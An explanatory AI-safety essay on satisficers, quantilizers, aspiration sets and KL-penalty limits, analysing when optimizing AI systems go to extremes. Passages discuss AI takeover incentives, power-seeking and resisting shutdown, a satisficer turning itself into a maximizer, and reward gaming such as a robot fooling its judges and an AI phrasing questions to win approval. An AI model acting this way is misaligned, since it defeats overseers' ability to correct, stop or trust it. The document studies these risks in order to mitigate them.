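In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the same task to show how simple ideas for controlling AI go wrong. If the AI scores higher the more water there is, 4,000 buckets are better than 4. An obvious remedy is to score the AI 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so that it gains nothing from a fifth.

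This AI is still a maximizer, because it picks the plan most likely to score 1. Suppose carrying four buckets and shutting down works 99.9% of the time. Building a second robot to refill the cauldron, in case the first breaks or somebody takes water out, might raise the chance to 99.99%. A third might raise it to 99.999%. Each robot adds less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero and the objective doesn't penalize building more, so the AI could fill the workshop with spare robots and guards to protect the water.

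Penalizing the AI for each extra robot would help. With a penalty of 0.0001 per robot, it would build the second, which adds 0.0009 to its expected score, but not the third, which adds only 0.00009. But the designers would also need a penalty for everything else it might do. If they forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, for example, it can build small machines that move the rest.

Such an AI won't always take extreme precautions. If seizing the workshop would start a fight with the sorcerer that the AI might lose, filling the cauldron quietly gives it a better chance of success. But it has this reason for restraint only as long as the sorcerer could win.

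A true satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches the threshold. If an AI filling a cauldron has a threshold of 0.999, carrying four buckets of water and shutting down is good enough, and the AI doesn't need to look for a better plan. But flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron, so the AI could accept that plan too.

The two kinds of agent also treat gambles differently. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes a satisficer that aims for an expected total of nine paperclips. Being 90% sure of having made ten meets that target. A commenter pointed out that a tiny chance of an enormous number would meet it equally well.

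| Plan | Expected number of paperclips | Chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| Make nine for certain | 9 | 100% |
| Take a 90% chance of making ten | 9 | 90% |
| Take a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts all three plans. An AI that maximizes the chance of having at least nine paperclips accepts only the safe one, though it may then keep recounting them to make sure. An ordinary paperclip maximizer takes the absurd gamble.

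A satisficer may accept many plans, so its behaviour depends on which plans it considers and how it chooses among those that pass. Suppose an AI generates a thousand plans that would fill the cauldron, and ten of them flood the workshop. If it picks at random, the risk of a flood is 1%. If it picks the plan with the shortest description, and that plan is "leave the tap on", a flood is certain. Even if the designers never intended the AI to maximize anything, a part of it that saves memory or time could still choose the extreme plan. Simon noticed the same gap in his account of chess players, and wrote that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined".

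Ties like these are normal for a satisficer but rare for a maximizer, because two plans seldom have exactly the same score. We therefore can't tell whether a satisficer is safe without knowing its tie-breaking rule, which the definition of satisficing doesn't specify. A quantilizer is one attempt to supply such a rule. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of options.

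A very high threshold can also make a satisficer behave almost exactly like a maximizer. If the designers of the cauldron AI set the threshold at 0.9995, carrying four buckets no longer qualifies, and only the more drastic plans remain.

### Could a satisficer build a maximizer?

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. If U is the utility function and E stands for expected value, then in general

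E(U, if an agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if an agent satisfices U)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Armstrong worries that when a plan is good enough for a satisficer to follow, becoming a maximizer to carry it out would usually be at least as good. This can be false if others punish the agent for being a maximizer. Becoming a maximizer is also less work if the plan is complicated and self-modification is simple. An AI that can't change its own code might instead build a separate maximizer.

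Several readers replied that a satisficer whose expected utility already reaches the threshold has nothing to gain by changing. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would be satisfactory, whereas remaining a satisficer might not be. If remaining unchanged were always enough, the AI would never do anything.

One commenter gave an example in which the change is necessary. Sally, who needs an expected total of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses, he offers her ten. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her threshold. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the nine and take the ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

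Another commenter objected that Sally needn't rewrite herself, because she could choose a strategy for the whole game in advance and stick to it. This is true, but she would then do what a maximizer does. The example also depends on her threshold. If she needed only 8.5, she could stay as she was. And if she maximized paperclips up to a cap of nine, she would expect 8.5 whether she took the nine or the ten.

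Armstrong shows that building a maximizer will often be among a satisficer's acceptable plans and may be one of the easiest. The title of his post overstates this, because a satisficer doesn't want one acceptable plan more than another. A satisficer that tends to choose the easiest plan is dangerous, but one with a well-designed rule against unfamiliar methods is much less so. Armstrong thinks such a rule would have to be extremely well programmed, since the AI could otherwise use a slightly different version of the forbidden method.

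Armstrong tried to design a satisficer that would also keep its expected utility above the threshold in future, which would rule out plans whose expected utility is likely to drop below it later. He found that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expected utility can never fall if it never learns anything new.

### Satisficers and power

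Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, reached a related conclusion by counting options. In an example from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an agent chooses a card from one of two boxes. Box A holds one card and Box B holds two. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three cards in six ways. Box B holds the most valuable card in four of the six, so a maximizer usually chooses Box B. Box B also holds the least valuable card in four of the six, so an agent that wanted the worst outcome would usually choose it too.

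Turner's satisficer picks at random among the cards worth at least 3, which are the 10 and the 5. In two of the six arrangements, both cards are in Box B, so it always chooses from that box. In the other four, each box holds one of them, so it is equally likely to choose from either box. No arrangement makes it favour Box A. Averaged over all six arrangements, it chooses from Box B two-thirds of the time.

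Power, in this work, is roughly the ability to bring about many different outcomes. An AI that lets people switch it off gives up most of what it could otherwise do. Suppose that accepting being switched off leads to one outcome, while resisting allows 99 others. A satisficer that picks at random from the outcomes scoring above its threshold lets people switch it off one time in a hundred, averaged over all the ways of assigning a fixed set of a hundred scores to the outcomes.

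This result depends largely on the random choice. If the AI instead accepted being switched off whenever that outcome was good enough, and half of the scores reached the threshold, it would accept shutdown half of the time. Turner's result therefore shows that satisficing by itself gives little protection, but it does not rule out a safer tie-breaking rule.

How the theorem applies to real systems depends on how training chooses their goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), studies procedures that take a utility function as input and choose according to it. The averages cover every rearrangement of that function, but developers don't pick a rearrangement at random. If they reward an AI for accepting shutdown, they are trying to produce one in which it does. The theorem doesn't measure how often they succeed, but it shows that they can't rely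 on the AI's indifference to higher scores, because most goals they might produce by accident would still favour keeping options open.

### Values that are easy to satisfy

Carlsmith raises the possibility that an AI would also leave most of the world alone if its values were satiable. It would still maximize utility, but it would get, say, 99% of its possible utility from a few cities' worth of energy and need whole galaxies for the last 1%.

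The effect on its incentives is easy to calculate. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed one 0. Let s be what it gets if it never tries, and p its chance of success. Then it has reason to try only if

p > s

An AI that already has 99% of what it wants should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 99%. The cauldron AI, which gets 0.999 from carrying four buckets, has even more to lose by trying to take over the workshop. But a paperclip maker that values resources in direct proportion to their amount, and is allowed only a thousandth of them, should try if its chance of success is above one in a thousand.

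This is only reassuring if takeover is risky. Carlsmith points out that an AI capable enough to be almost certain of success might take over for the last 1%. Disliking the means of takeover could still stop it. If it disliked lying to people or hurting them enough to subtract 0.02 from the value of taking over, even a certain takeover would be worth only 0.98 to it, and it would prefer the 0.99 it could have without one. But it would have to dislike every available route, and a very capable AI might find one that involved neither lying nor violence.

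The AI would also have to trust people to keep giving it what it needs. If it thought there was a 10% chance that they would cut it off completely, s would fall from 0.99 to about 0.89, and riskier attempts would become worthwhile. Carlsmith therefore suggests that credible commitments to share power could reduce the danger.

Values can also be partly satiable. Suppose an AI wants its users to be satisfied, its answers to be accurate and, very slightly, the universe to contain as many prime numbers written on stone as possible. The first two wishes may need only a data centre, but the third could use any amount of stone. Carlsmith notes that the least satiable part of an AI's values will eventually account for most of the resources it uses, even if that part adds very little to its utility. This AI would have little reason to risk attempting a takeover, but if it came to control everything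 anyway, it might still cut up whole mountains to write prime numbers on.

### Where does the threshold come from?

Simon shows how the house seller could work out the lowest price she should accept each day. It equals what she can expect to get by waiting, if she sets her later prices optimally. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell within three days. On the last day she has to accept whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. So on the second day she should hold out for at least $15,000, which gives her an expected price of $16,250. On the first day, then, she should refuse anything below $16,250.

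This calculation gives a principled threshold, but only by maximizing the expected price. That requires an exact value function and good knowledge of future offers. If values are indeterminate, there is no single quantity to maximize, so this kind of calculation can't set the threshold.

Simon expects people who lack the necessary information to lower their aspirations when satisfactory options are hard to find and raise them when such options are easy to find. He remarks that this tends to leave people with close to a single satisfactory option. The same habit would be dangerous in a powerful AI, which would find satisfactory options very easily, raise its threshold repeatedly, and end up close to the maximum. It would behave more like a maximizer as it became more capable.

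A fixed threshold avoids this, but indeterminate values make it hard to say what the threshold means. Doubling every score on a precisification doesn't change its ranking of futures or gambles. But a future that scored 4 now scores 8, so it passes a threshold of 6 that it used to fail. The designers therefore can't apply the same threshold to every precisification unless they first put them all on a common scale. Armstrong's formula appears to avoid the difficulty only because it assumes that a point of pleasure and a point of preference satisfaction are comparable.

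Even if the designers agree on a scale, an AI that must meet the threshold on every precisification may have no acceptable option. None of the four invented futures scores at least 8 at every weight from 5% to 95%, and the share of futures that pass on every precisification can fall very quickly as the threshold rises.

Simon says that a person whose search finds nothing satisfactory may lower her standards or look for new options. If an AI lowers the threshold to 7, the balanced future is the only one of the four that passes. If the AI keeps the threshold at 8 and searches more widely, the threshold pushes the search towards strange futures, because ordinary ones can't meet it. The AI may find a real improvement, such as a medicine that makes people happy without changing anything else. It may also find the future in which it alters people to want only for the sun to rise, which scores well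 for both pleasure and wishes if the AI keeps everyone cheerful.

Setting a separate minimum for each component doesn't remove the problem. If a future scores at least 6 for pleasure and at least 6 for wishes, every weighted sum of the two is also at least 6. Simon's rule for comparing jobs is therefore close to the strict standard, except that the difficult judgement is where to set the minimums instead of the weights. One of Armstrong's commenters thought that a long list of minimums would still make an AI safer. People care about hundreds or thousands of things, many of which depend on one another, so it would be hard for an AI to provide enough of most of them while ruining the rest. Clean rivers, for example, help to protect fish even if fish aren't on the list. This seems right for things that are closely connected today, but a sufficiently inventive AI might find a way to provide one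 without the other.

The AI must also apply its thresholds to each possible outcome, not only to the average. Consider a coin toss between the calm future, which scores 9 for pleasure and 4 for wishes, and the striving future, which scores 5 and 7. The toss averages 7 for pleasure and 5.5 for wishes, so its expected score is at least 5.5 at every possible weight. A satisficer that needs an expected score of 5.5 on every precisification can therefore accept the toss, even though neither future reaches 5.5 on every precisification. The calm future scores below 5.5 when the weight on wishes is above 0.7, and the striving future does when it is below 0.25.

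A more modest threshold would be to accept only plans that leave the world at least as good as it is now, according to every precisification. This needs no common scale, since each precisification compares a future only with the present. If the AI can keep things as they are, there is also always at least one acceptable plan. But the present contains a great deal of misery, and the AI could meet this threshold by doing nothing. If the designers require an improvement, they again have to choose a number, this time for how large the improvement must be.

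### Settling for less on purpose

Philosophers have argued about whether settling for less is ever reasonable in its own right. Simon's house seller would take more if she could get it without the risk of waiting. But Michael Slote, who defended satisficing in the 1980s, thought a person could reasonably turn down something better even when it was freely available. Someone who has had enough lunch may refuse a free dessert that she would have enjoyed. Slote extended this to morality. A hotel manager who gives a family whose car has broken down the first decent room he finds has treated them well, even if a slightly nicer one was available.

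Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that moral theories requiring only a good enough outcome permit far too much. They let an agent bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. For example, if saving eight of ten trapped miners counts as good enough, a simple satisficing theory permits someone to jam the lift carrying them to the surface once eight are out. Bradley formulates several versions of the theory and argues that they all have this defect, including those meant to allow a worse outcome only when a better one would require a personal sacrifice.

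The objection also applies to AI in practice. Suppose the world is on course for a future that scores 90, and an AI accepts any plan that scores at least 60. It could lower the score to 60 only because it considered that plan first. A rule against leaving the world worse off than if the AI did nothing would prevent this. But the AI could still choose the striving future over the balanced one, even though the balanced one is better at every weight Armstrong allows.

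Unlike the diner who turns down a dessert she knows she would enjoy, an AI that pursues a proxy has only a plan's score to go on. Extremal Goodhart is a reason to distrust very high scores, so refusing a plan with one may be sensible caution. This answers Bradley's objection where the proxy has become unreliable, but not where it still works. If the AI can save ten miners instead of eight by a safe and familiar method, a threshold of eight does not justify leaving two behind.

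Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to defend satisficing by basing it on effort. On his view, morality can demand only so much willpower, but people must do as much good as they can with the effort they do make. Nobody may jam the lift, because leaving it alone would save more people and take no more effort. Slater objects in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that someone who made more effort than morality demanded would then do wrong if she could have done more good with the same effort. Chappell's version also offers little help with AI, because it isn't clear what limited willpower would mean for a machine. If designers replaced willpower with a limit on computing time or energy, Chappell's rule would require the AI to get the highest score it could within that limit, making it a maximizer again.

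## Can an AI be built to optimize less hard?

An AI that uses a threshold to decide which plans are acceptable still has to choose among them, and a bad way of choosing can lead it back to extreme plans. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantilizer, which chooses partly at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design.

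### Quantilizers

A quantilizer needs a score for every action and a base distribution, which is a trusted distribution of actions to draw from. The base distribution might, for example, give each action the probability that a person in the AI's place would take it. The quantilizer then follows three steps:

1. Rank the actions by score.
2. Keep the best-scoring actions that together have a probability of α under the base distribution.
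3. Pick one of those at random, in the same proportions as the base distribution.

If α is 100%, the AI imitates people. As α shrinks, the AI gets closer to choosing the best-scoring action that a person might conceivably take. MIRI gives the example of an AI trying to reduce deaths from cancer. Giving people another fatal disease would score well, but hardly anyone would do it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

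Keeping only a fraction α of the distribution makes the surviving actions at most 1/α times as likely as before. So for any cost c that is never negative,

E(c, quantilizer) ≤ (1/α) · E(c, base distribution)

If people attempting a task would cause a disaster one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with α = 1% would cause one at most 1% of the time. The risk reaches 1% only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. The table shows how this limit changes with α, and how much the AI gains if scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve.

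| Fraction kept (α) | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average | Highest possible disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 100% |

Each row multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less to the score than the row before. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

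The bound suits indeterminate values well because it holds for every cost function, so designers can apply it without first choosing one way to make those values precise. If ordinary human actions rarely lead to futures that are terrible under a given weight on people's wishes, a quantilizer's actions lead to those futures at most 1/α times as often.

The AI still needs an exact score to rank actions, but a questionable weight does less damage. Suppose the calm, striving, balanced and grey futures are equally likely under the base distribution, and the AI ranks them with a weight of 5% on wishes. A maximizer always picks the calm future, which scores 4.25 if the weight on wishes is 95%. A quantilizer that keeps the top half is equally likely to pick the calm or the balanced future, so its average score at the 95% weight is about 5.6.

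Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examines when the guarantee holds. Carey treats the true value of an action as its proxy score plus a hidden part that the designers failed to write down. Suppose the hidden part is never positive, and people's own actions lose at most k through it on average. Then

true value of the quantilizer ≥ its average proxy score − k/α

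Carey credits Taylor with a proof that, under these conditions, no other kind of strategy has a better guarantee. But hidden benefits can invalidate that guarantee. If half of a doctor's usual treatments have hidden benefits worth 1,000 and half have hidden harms worth 1,000, the average is zero and the doctor seems safe to imitate. But if the harmful treatments score slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with α = 50% will prescribe only those. When the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

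Carey also ran quantilizers in three simulated environments with misleading proxies. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an AI trained to maximize the proxy leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing did better than the maximizer at the true task in all three environments. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, with α = 1%, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

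### Repeated choices and new tasks

The bound applies to a single choice. If an AI quantilizes a hundred times with the 1% risk per choice shown in the table, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. People making the same hundred choices would have about a 1% chance of one.

A sequence of steps can be worse than any one of them. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row, and people take each one 1% of the time, independently of the others. People would complete the sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts. But if each step is the best-scoring 1% of what people do at that point, a quantilizer with α = 1% will complete the sequence every time.

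The AI could instead quantilize once, over entire plans, which restores the original bound but loses most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 steps whose scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top 1% at every step gains about 267 points over the average human plan, while choosing from the top 1% of whole plans gains only about 27.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* looks for something in between. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The post assumes that the hidden harm is an unknown penalty in the reward function, and gives an algorithm for which finding a suitable policy is about as easy as finding an optimal one. But a penalty that accumulates step by step may not capture harm that arises only from a combination of actions.

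It is also unclear where a trusted base distribution would come from. People's behaviour is an obvious source, but an excellent model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the AI nothing to choose from. People often overlook plans they wouldn't object to, so designers could vary the model's starting point to bring out more of them, but they would then have to decide which starting points to trust.

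Suppose no human has done a task, and people's plans for it would succeed one time in a million. To make success likely, α has to be about one in a million, so disasters may become up to a million times as likely. If people attempting the task would cause a disaster one time in a billion, the AI's chance of causing one is at most 0.1%. If they would cause a disaster more often than they would succeed, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no protection. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks people can already do, at least occasionally, without much danger.

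A language model could serve as the base distribution. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing many answers from a model that has had no reinforcement learning and choosing at random among the highest-scoring. Even picking the best of 100 answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw. But performance would probably be too poor for practical use, according to the post. A plan that sounds human also isn't necessarily safe, because people write scams, propaganda and instructions for making weapons.

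*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds a new agent, so the result might not be a quantilizer. MIRI replies that handing control to a maximizer would be a bizarre action, and therefore unlikely under the base distribution. This is convincing if the distribution describes what nurses or accountants do, but less so if it describes what software engineers do, since writing optimization programs is part of their job.

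### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose designers choose a range of acceptable expected results, called an aspiration set. The agent makes its expected result fall inside this range instead of maximizing anything.

Suppose an AI has two days to plant trees, and the expected total should be between 90 and 110. On the second day it must plant either 40 or 100, but by choosing between them at random it can achieve any average from 40 to 100. It can plant 30 on the first day, perhaps because a small planting disturbs the soil least, and aim for an average of 60 to 80 on the second. If it prefers the small planting on the second day as well, it can plant 40 trees with probability two-thirds and 100 with probability one-third, for an average of 60.

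The general algorithm works backwards from the end to find which expected results are within reach from each state. It then works forwards, giving the agent a new target after every step. Each new target must be achievable, and the targets for the possible next states must average out to a value within the original range. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet its aspiration whenever that is possible, provided it has an accurate model of a finite world and can never return to an earlier state. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, except for one preparatory search, where they have only a conjecture supported by simulations.

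The guarantee covers only the average. In the example, the AI will actually plant either 70 trees or 130, both outside the range of 90 to 110. A tiny chance of an astronomical number of trees could also give the right expected total, so, like Armstrong's satisficer, the agent might accept such a gamble. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low. Designers can also include probabilities in the aspiration, but only for events they anticipate. For example, they could require at least a 99% chance of filling a cauldron and at most a 0.1% chance of flooding the workshop.

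Because the agent isn't maximizing, it usually has several ways to meet its aspiration, and it can use that freedom for safety. One criterion is what Dima and colleagues call disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. They compute it as

H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a))

where H(s, a) is the disordering potential after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions. If each action has its own certain result, H(s) is just the logarithm of the number of different histories the agent could bring about. An agent that prefers low values would therefore tend to avoid acquiring the kind of power Turner studied. Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing even this, since optimizing a safety criterion could have unintended consequences of its own. They would have the agent choose at random,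 with safer actions more likely.

The design also doesn't need exact weights, because an aspiration can cover several quantities without combining them into a single score. For example, the agent could aim to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. If people's values don't determine how much wishes count against pleasure, the designers can shape the set of acceptable outcomes to allow for a range of weightings.

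This works for the strict standard but not for the permissive one. The algorithm requires a convex set, so the average of any two acceptable results must also be acceptable. Futures that score at least 6 at every weight from 5% to 95% form such a set, but those that score at least 6 at one or more of those weights don't. For example, a future that scores 6.4 for pleasure and 0 for wishes passes when the weight on wishes is 5%, and one that scores 0 for pleasure and 6.4 for wishes passes when it is 95%. A coin toss between them averages 3.2 for both pleasure and wishes, so it fails at every weight.

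### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Another way to restrain an AI is to reward it for a high score and penalize it for behaving differently from a reference, such as a person or an earlier model. Carey shows that if the AI picks the action with the best total of reward and penalty, the losses can be unlimited. When actions vary continuously, any exact action has zero probability among the reference's demonstrations, so we can't infer how good it is from their average quality.

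Developers of language models usually apply the penalty to the entire distribution of the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then train the language model to get high rewards from it. They subtract a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution P has moved from the reference Q:

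KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Enormous errors are then rare, but they can still be too common for the penalty to work.

To see why, suppose the AI has to raise its average reward by at least 10. It can do this by making rewards above t happen with probability 10/t. The table gives the KL divergence when the original probability of such rewards was 1/t² (heavy-tailed) and when it was e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

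| Reward (t) | New probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

The penalty stays about the same however extreme the rewards are if the tail is light, but it almost vanishes if the tail is heavy. The AI can then get a huge average reward by behaving normally nearly all the time and very rarely producing something the reward model wildly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that the optimization achieves no more true value than the reference model did. It needn't involve a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, though the penalty does little to rule one out.

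They also prove that relaxing the penalty can raise true value as far as one likes if true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice. Even if the errors are heavy-tailed, training might not find the policies that exploit them. A designer can also prevent the problem by limiting the reward.

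In the last row of the table, the extreme rewards have become ten million times as likely, yet the divergence is only 0.00015. A quantilizer with α = 1% has a much larger divergence, about 4.6, but it can't make any action more than 100 times as likely. The quantilizer protects better against rare disasters because it restricts every action separately, while a KL penalty restricts only an average.

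Even so, a quantilizer can be useless when the errors in its proxy are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among all options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of true value, raising the threshold eventually selects for error alone, and the chosen options are no better on average than the full set. Taylor's bound still limits the harm, but the quantilizer no longer provides any benefit to offset it.

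In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) try to control rare disasters by having developers choose which parts of the reward distribution to improve, such as the lowest-scoring 1% of answers, instead of raising the average reward. This should help with harmful answers that the reward model scores low, but it can't be relied on for those the model mistakenly scores high, because they aren't in that 1%.

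### Combining precisifications

Designers could also let the AI remain a maximizer but choose an objective that favors extremes less. Three ways of combining pleasure with fulfilled wishes give different answers for the following invented futures.

| Future | Pleasure | Wishes fulfilled | Equally weighted sum | Worst case | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4.3 | 4.69 |
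| Comfortable | 8 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 5.63 | 6.11 |
| Even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The weighted sum favours the blissful future. The worst case, which is the lowest score at any weight from 5% to 95%, favours the even one. The smooth minimum that Armstrong suggested favours the comfortable future, because it gives some credit for the higher of the two scores. He didn't specify a formula, so the table uses a common one, where P is pleasure and W is wishes fulfilled:

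S = −ln((e⁻ᴾ + e⁻ᵂ)/2)

Maximizing the worst case or the smooth minimum also prevents the all-or-nothing choices that a weighted sum can produce. In the earlier example, an AI divides one unit of resources between pleasure and preferences, with linear returns. It gives all of it to pleasure if it maximizes a weighted sum with a weight of 0.3 on preferences, but divides it equally if it maximizes the worst case or the smooth minimum.

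But that equal division depends on the units. If we count each unit of pleasure as two, the AI that maximizes the worst case gives pleasure only a third of the resources, since pleasure now needs fewer resources to reach a given score. Nothing in people's indeterminate values fixes the right units. Maximizing the worst case also gives a great deal of influence to any precisification on which high scores are hard to achieve. If nearly every future scores close to zero on one precisification, the AI will pursue small improvements on that one, however much they lower the scores on the others. Neither method protects anything the designers left out of the objective.

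### Staying where the models agree

In *Goodhart*, Steiner advises avoiding conditions in which models of human preferences diverge. An AI could follow this advice by scoring each plan with many such models and rejecting any plan whose scores are too far apart. The blissful future scores 9.7 at a weight of 5% and 4.3 at 95%, the comfortable one scores 7.9 and 5.6, and the even one scores 6 at both. A rule that allowed a difference of at most 3 would reject only the blissful future.

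Every sensible model would give human extinction a very low score, so the AI should require a plan to reach a minimum score as well as agreement among the models. The models could also share a mistake, particularly if they learned from the same data. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that a plan is safe.

Steiner sees this as a division of labour, in which one technique keeps the AI in familiar conditions and another stops it from doing obviously bad things there. He thinks preferences about how the AI should interpret people are difficult to divide this way, because they concern the whole system and no single part can handle them. An AI that imitated human reasoning might handle them better, because it would share some of people's judgement about when to stop. But Steiner worries that an AI fast and capable enough to compete would no longer reason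 much like a person.

When an AI can't avoid an unfamiliar choice, it could ask people first. Asking is most valuable before an irreversible step. An AI planning a reservoir, for example, can survey the valley without much consultation because the survey doesn't rule out any options, but it should ask before flooding the villages.

If human values are indeterminate, the purpose of asking people what they want is to let those who will live with the result make the choice. Asking can't reveal the true weight on their wishes, because there isn't one. Sartre's student could reasonably join the Free French or stay with his mother partly because it was his own life. An AI that enlisted him without asking couldn't justify it on the grounds that neither option was worse.

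The answers are only as reliable as people's understanding of the plan. Steiner says human supervision works, though slowly, when people understand what the AI is doing, but "fails dramatically" when they don't. In one experiment he cites, people were training a simulated robot to pick up a ball. It learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. He recommends checks that are harder for an AI to fake than to pass honestly, such as inspecting the whole pool before rewarding a dolphin for collecting rubbish.

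A maximizer that needs permission also has a reason to word its questions so that people say yes. It could do this without lying, because the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. The people it asks should see where the whole plan leads as well as the next step, or they may approve a long series of small changes that they would have rejected as a whole. Almost every step is irreversible to some degree, so somebody has to decide which ones are serious enough to ask about.

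### What limited optimization costs

All these designs give up some performance, and how much depends on the task. In the bell-curve example, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% gains 1.75 standard deviations, and keeping only the top 0.01% would slightly more than double that gain. The loss would hardly matter for writing a business letter, but a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% would almost always fail to design a drug that only one plan in a billion would produce.

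*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing a language model is probably uncompetitive even for ordinary tasks. Choosing the best of 100 answers takes 100 times the computing but narrows the choice by less than seven bits, or seven yes-or-no questions. A developer could probably get more from a larger model trained for longer. One reply was that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems trained to maximize a score, and make sense when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering.

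Taylor suggests one way to reduce the loss: designers restrict the AI's effects in one domain and leave it free elsewhere, which MIRI calls targeted impact. An AI that managed a warehouse might optimize the shelves without restriction while its messages to the outside world stayed close to what a human manager would send. For this to work, the designers would need to know which domain was dangerous.

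Competition makes restraint harder to maintain. Suppose two companies run quantilizers with α = 1%, and one lowers α to 0.1%. Its average score rises by 0.7 standard deviations, which may be enough to win customers. The highest possible disaster rate rises tenfold, but other people bear much of that risk. The second company now has a reason to lower α too. Because the actual disaster rate can be lower than this maximum, both may go on lowering α for years without an accident and conclude that the maximum overstated the risk.

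Carlsmith asks why anyone would want a less optimized future, since that sounds like a worse one, though he makes an exception for moral uncertainty. He would be right if people had exact values and an AI maximized exactly those, because holding it back would then only lose value. One answer is that the AI will be maximizing a proxy, and a plan that scores lower on the proxy may be better by people's own values. This would be a good reason for restraint even if those values were exact.

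Indeterminacy can also justify restraint, because a future that scores lower than another on one precisification can score higher on a different one. The comfortable future scores lower than the blissful one when wishes and pleasure have equal weight, but higher whenever the weight on wishes is above about 57%. If no weight is correct, choosing the comfortable future isn't a mistake, and neither is rejecting a future that is an enormous gain on one precisification but a serious harm on another. This justifies restraint only when the ranking of the futures differs between precisifications, not when one safe future is better than another on all of them.

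## Do trained AI systems push to extremes?

The argument that an AI will go to extremes assumes a strong maximizer, but nobody has built an AI that searches every possible future for the best one. Developers train a language model on a lot of text and then adjust it until its answers score well on some proxy. Experiments can partly answer whether such systems also go to extremes. Researchers have tested how the quality of a model's answers changes as developers optimize harder against a proxy, and whether a model can keep a quantity within a range when that is its task.

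### The true score rises, then falls

Asking people to judge every answer is expensive, so it is hard to see exactly where a proxy stops tracking what they want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used those labels to train and check smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

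They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. These formulas fitted the gold score:

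best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d is how far the optimized model has moved from the original, measured as the square root of the KL divergence between them. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline.

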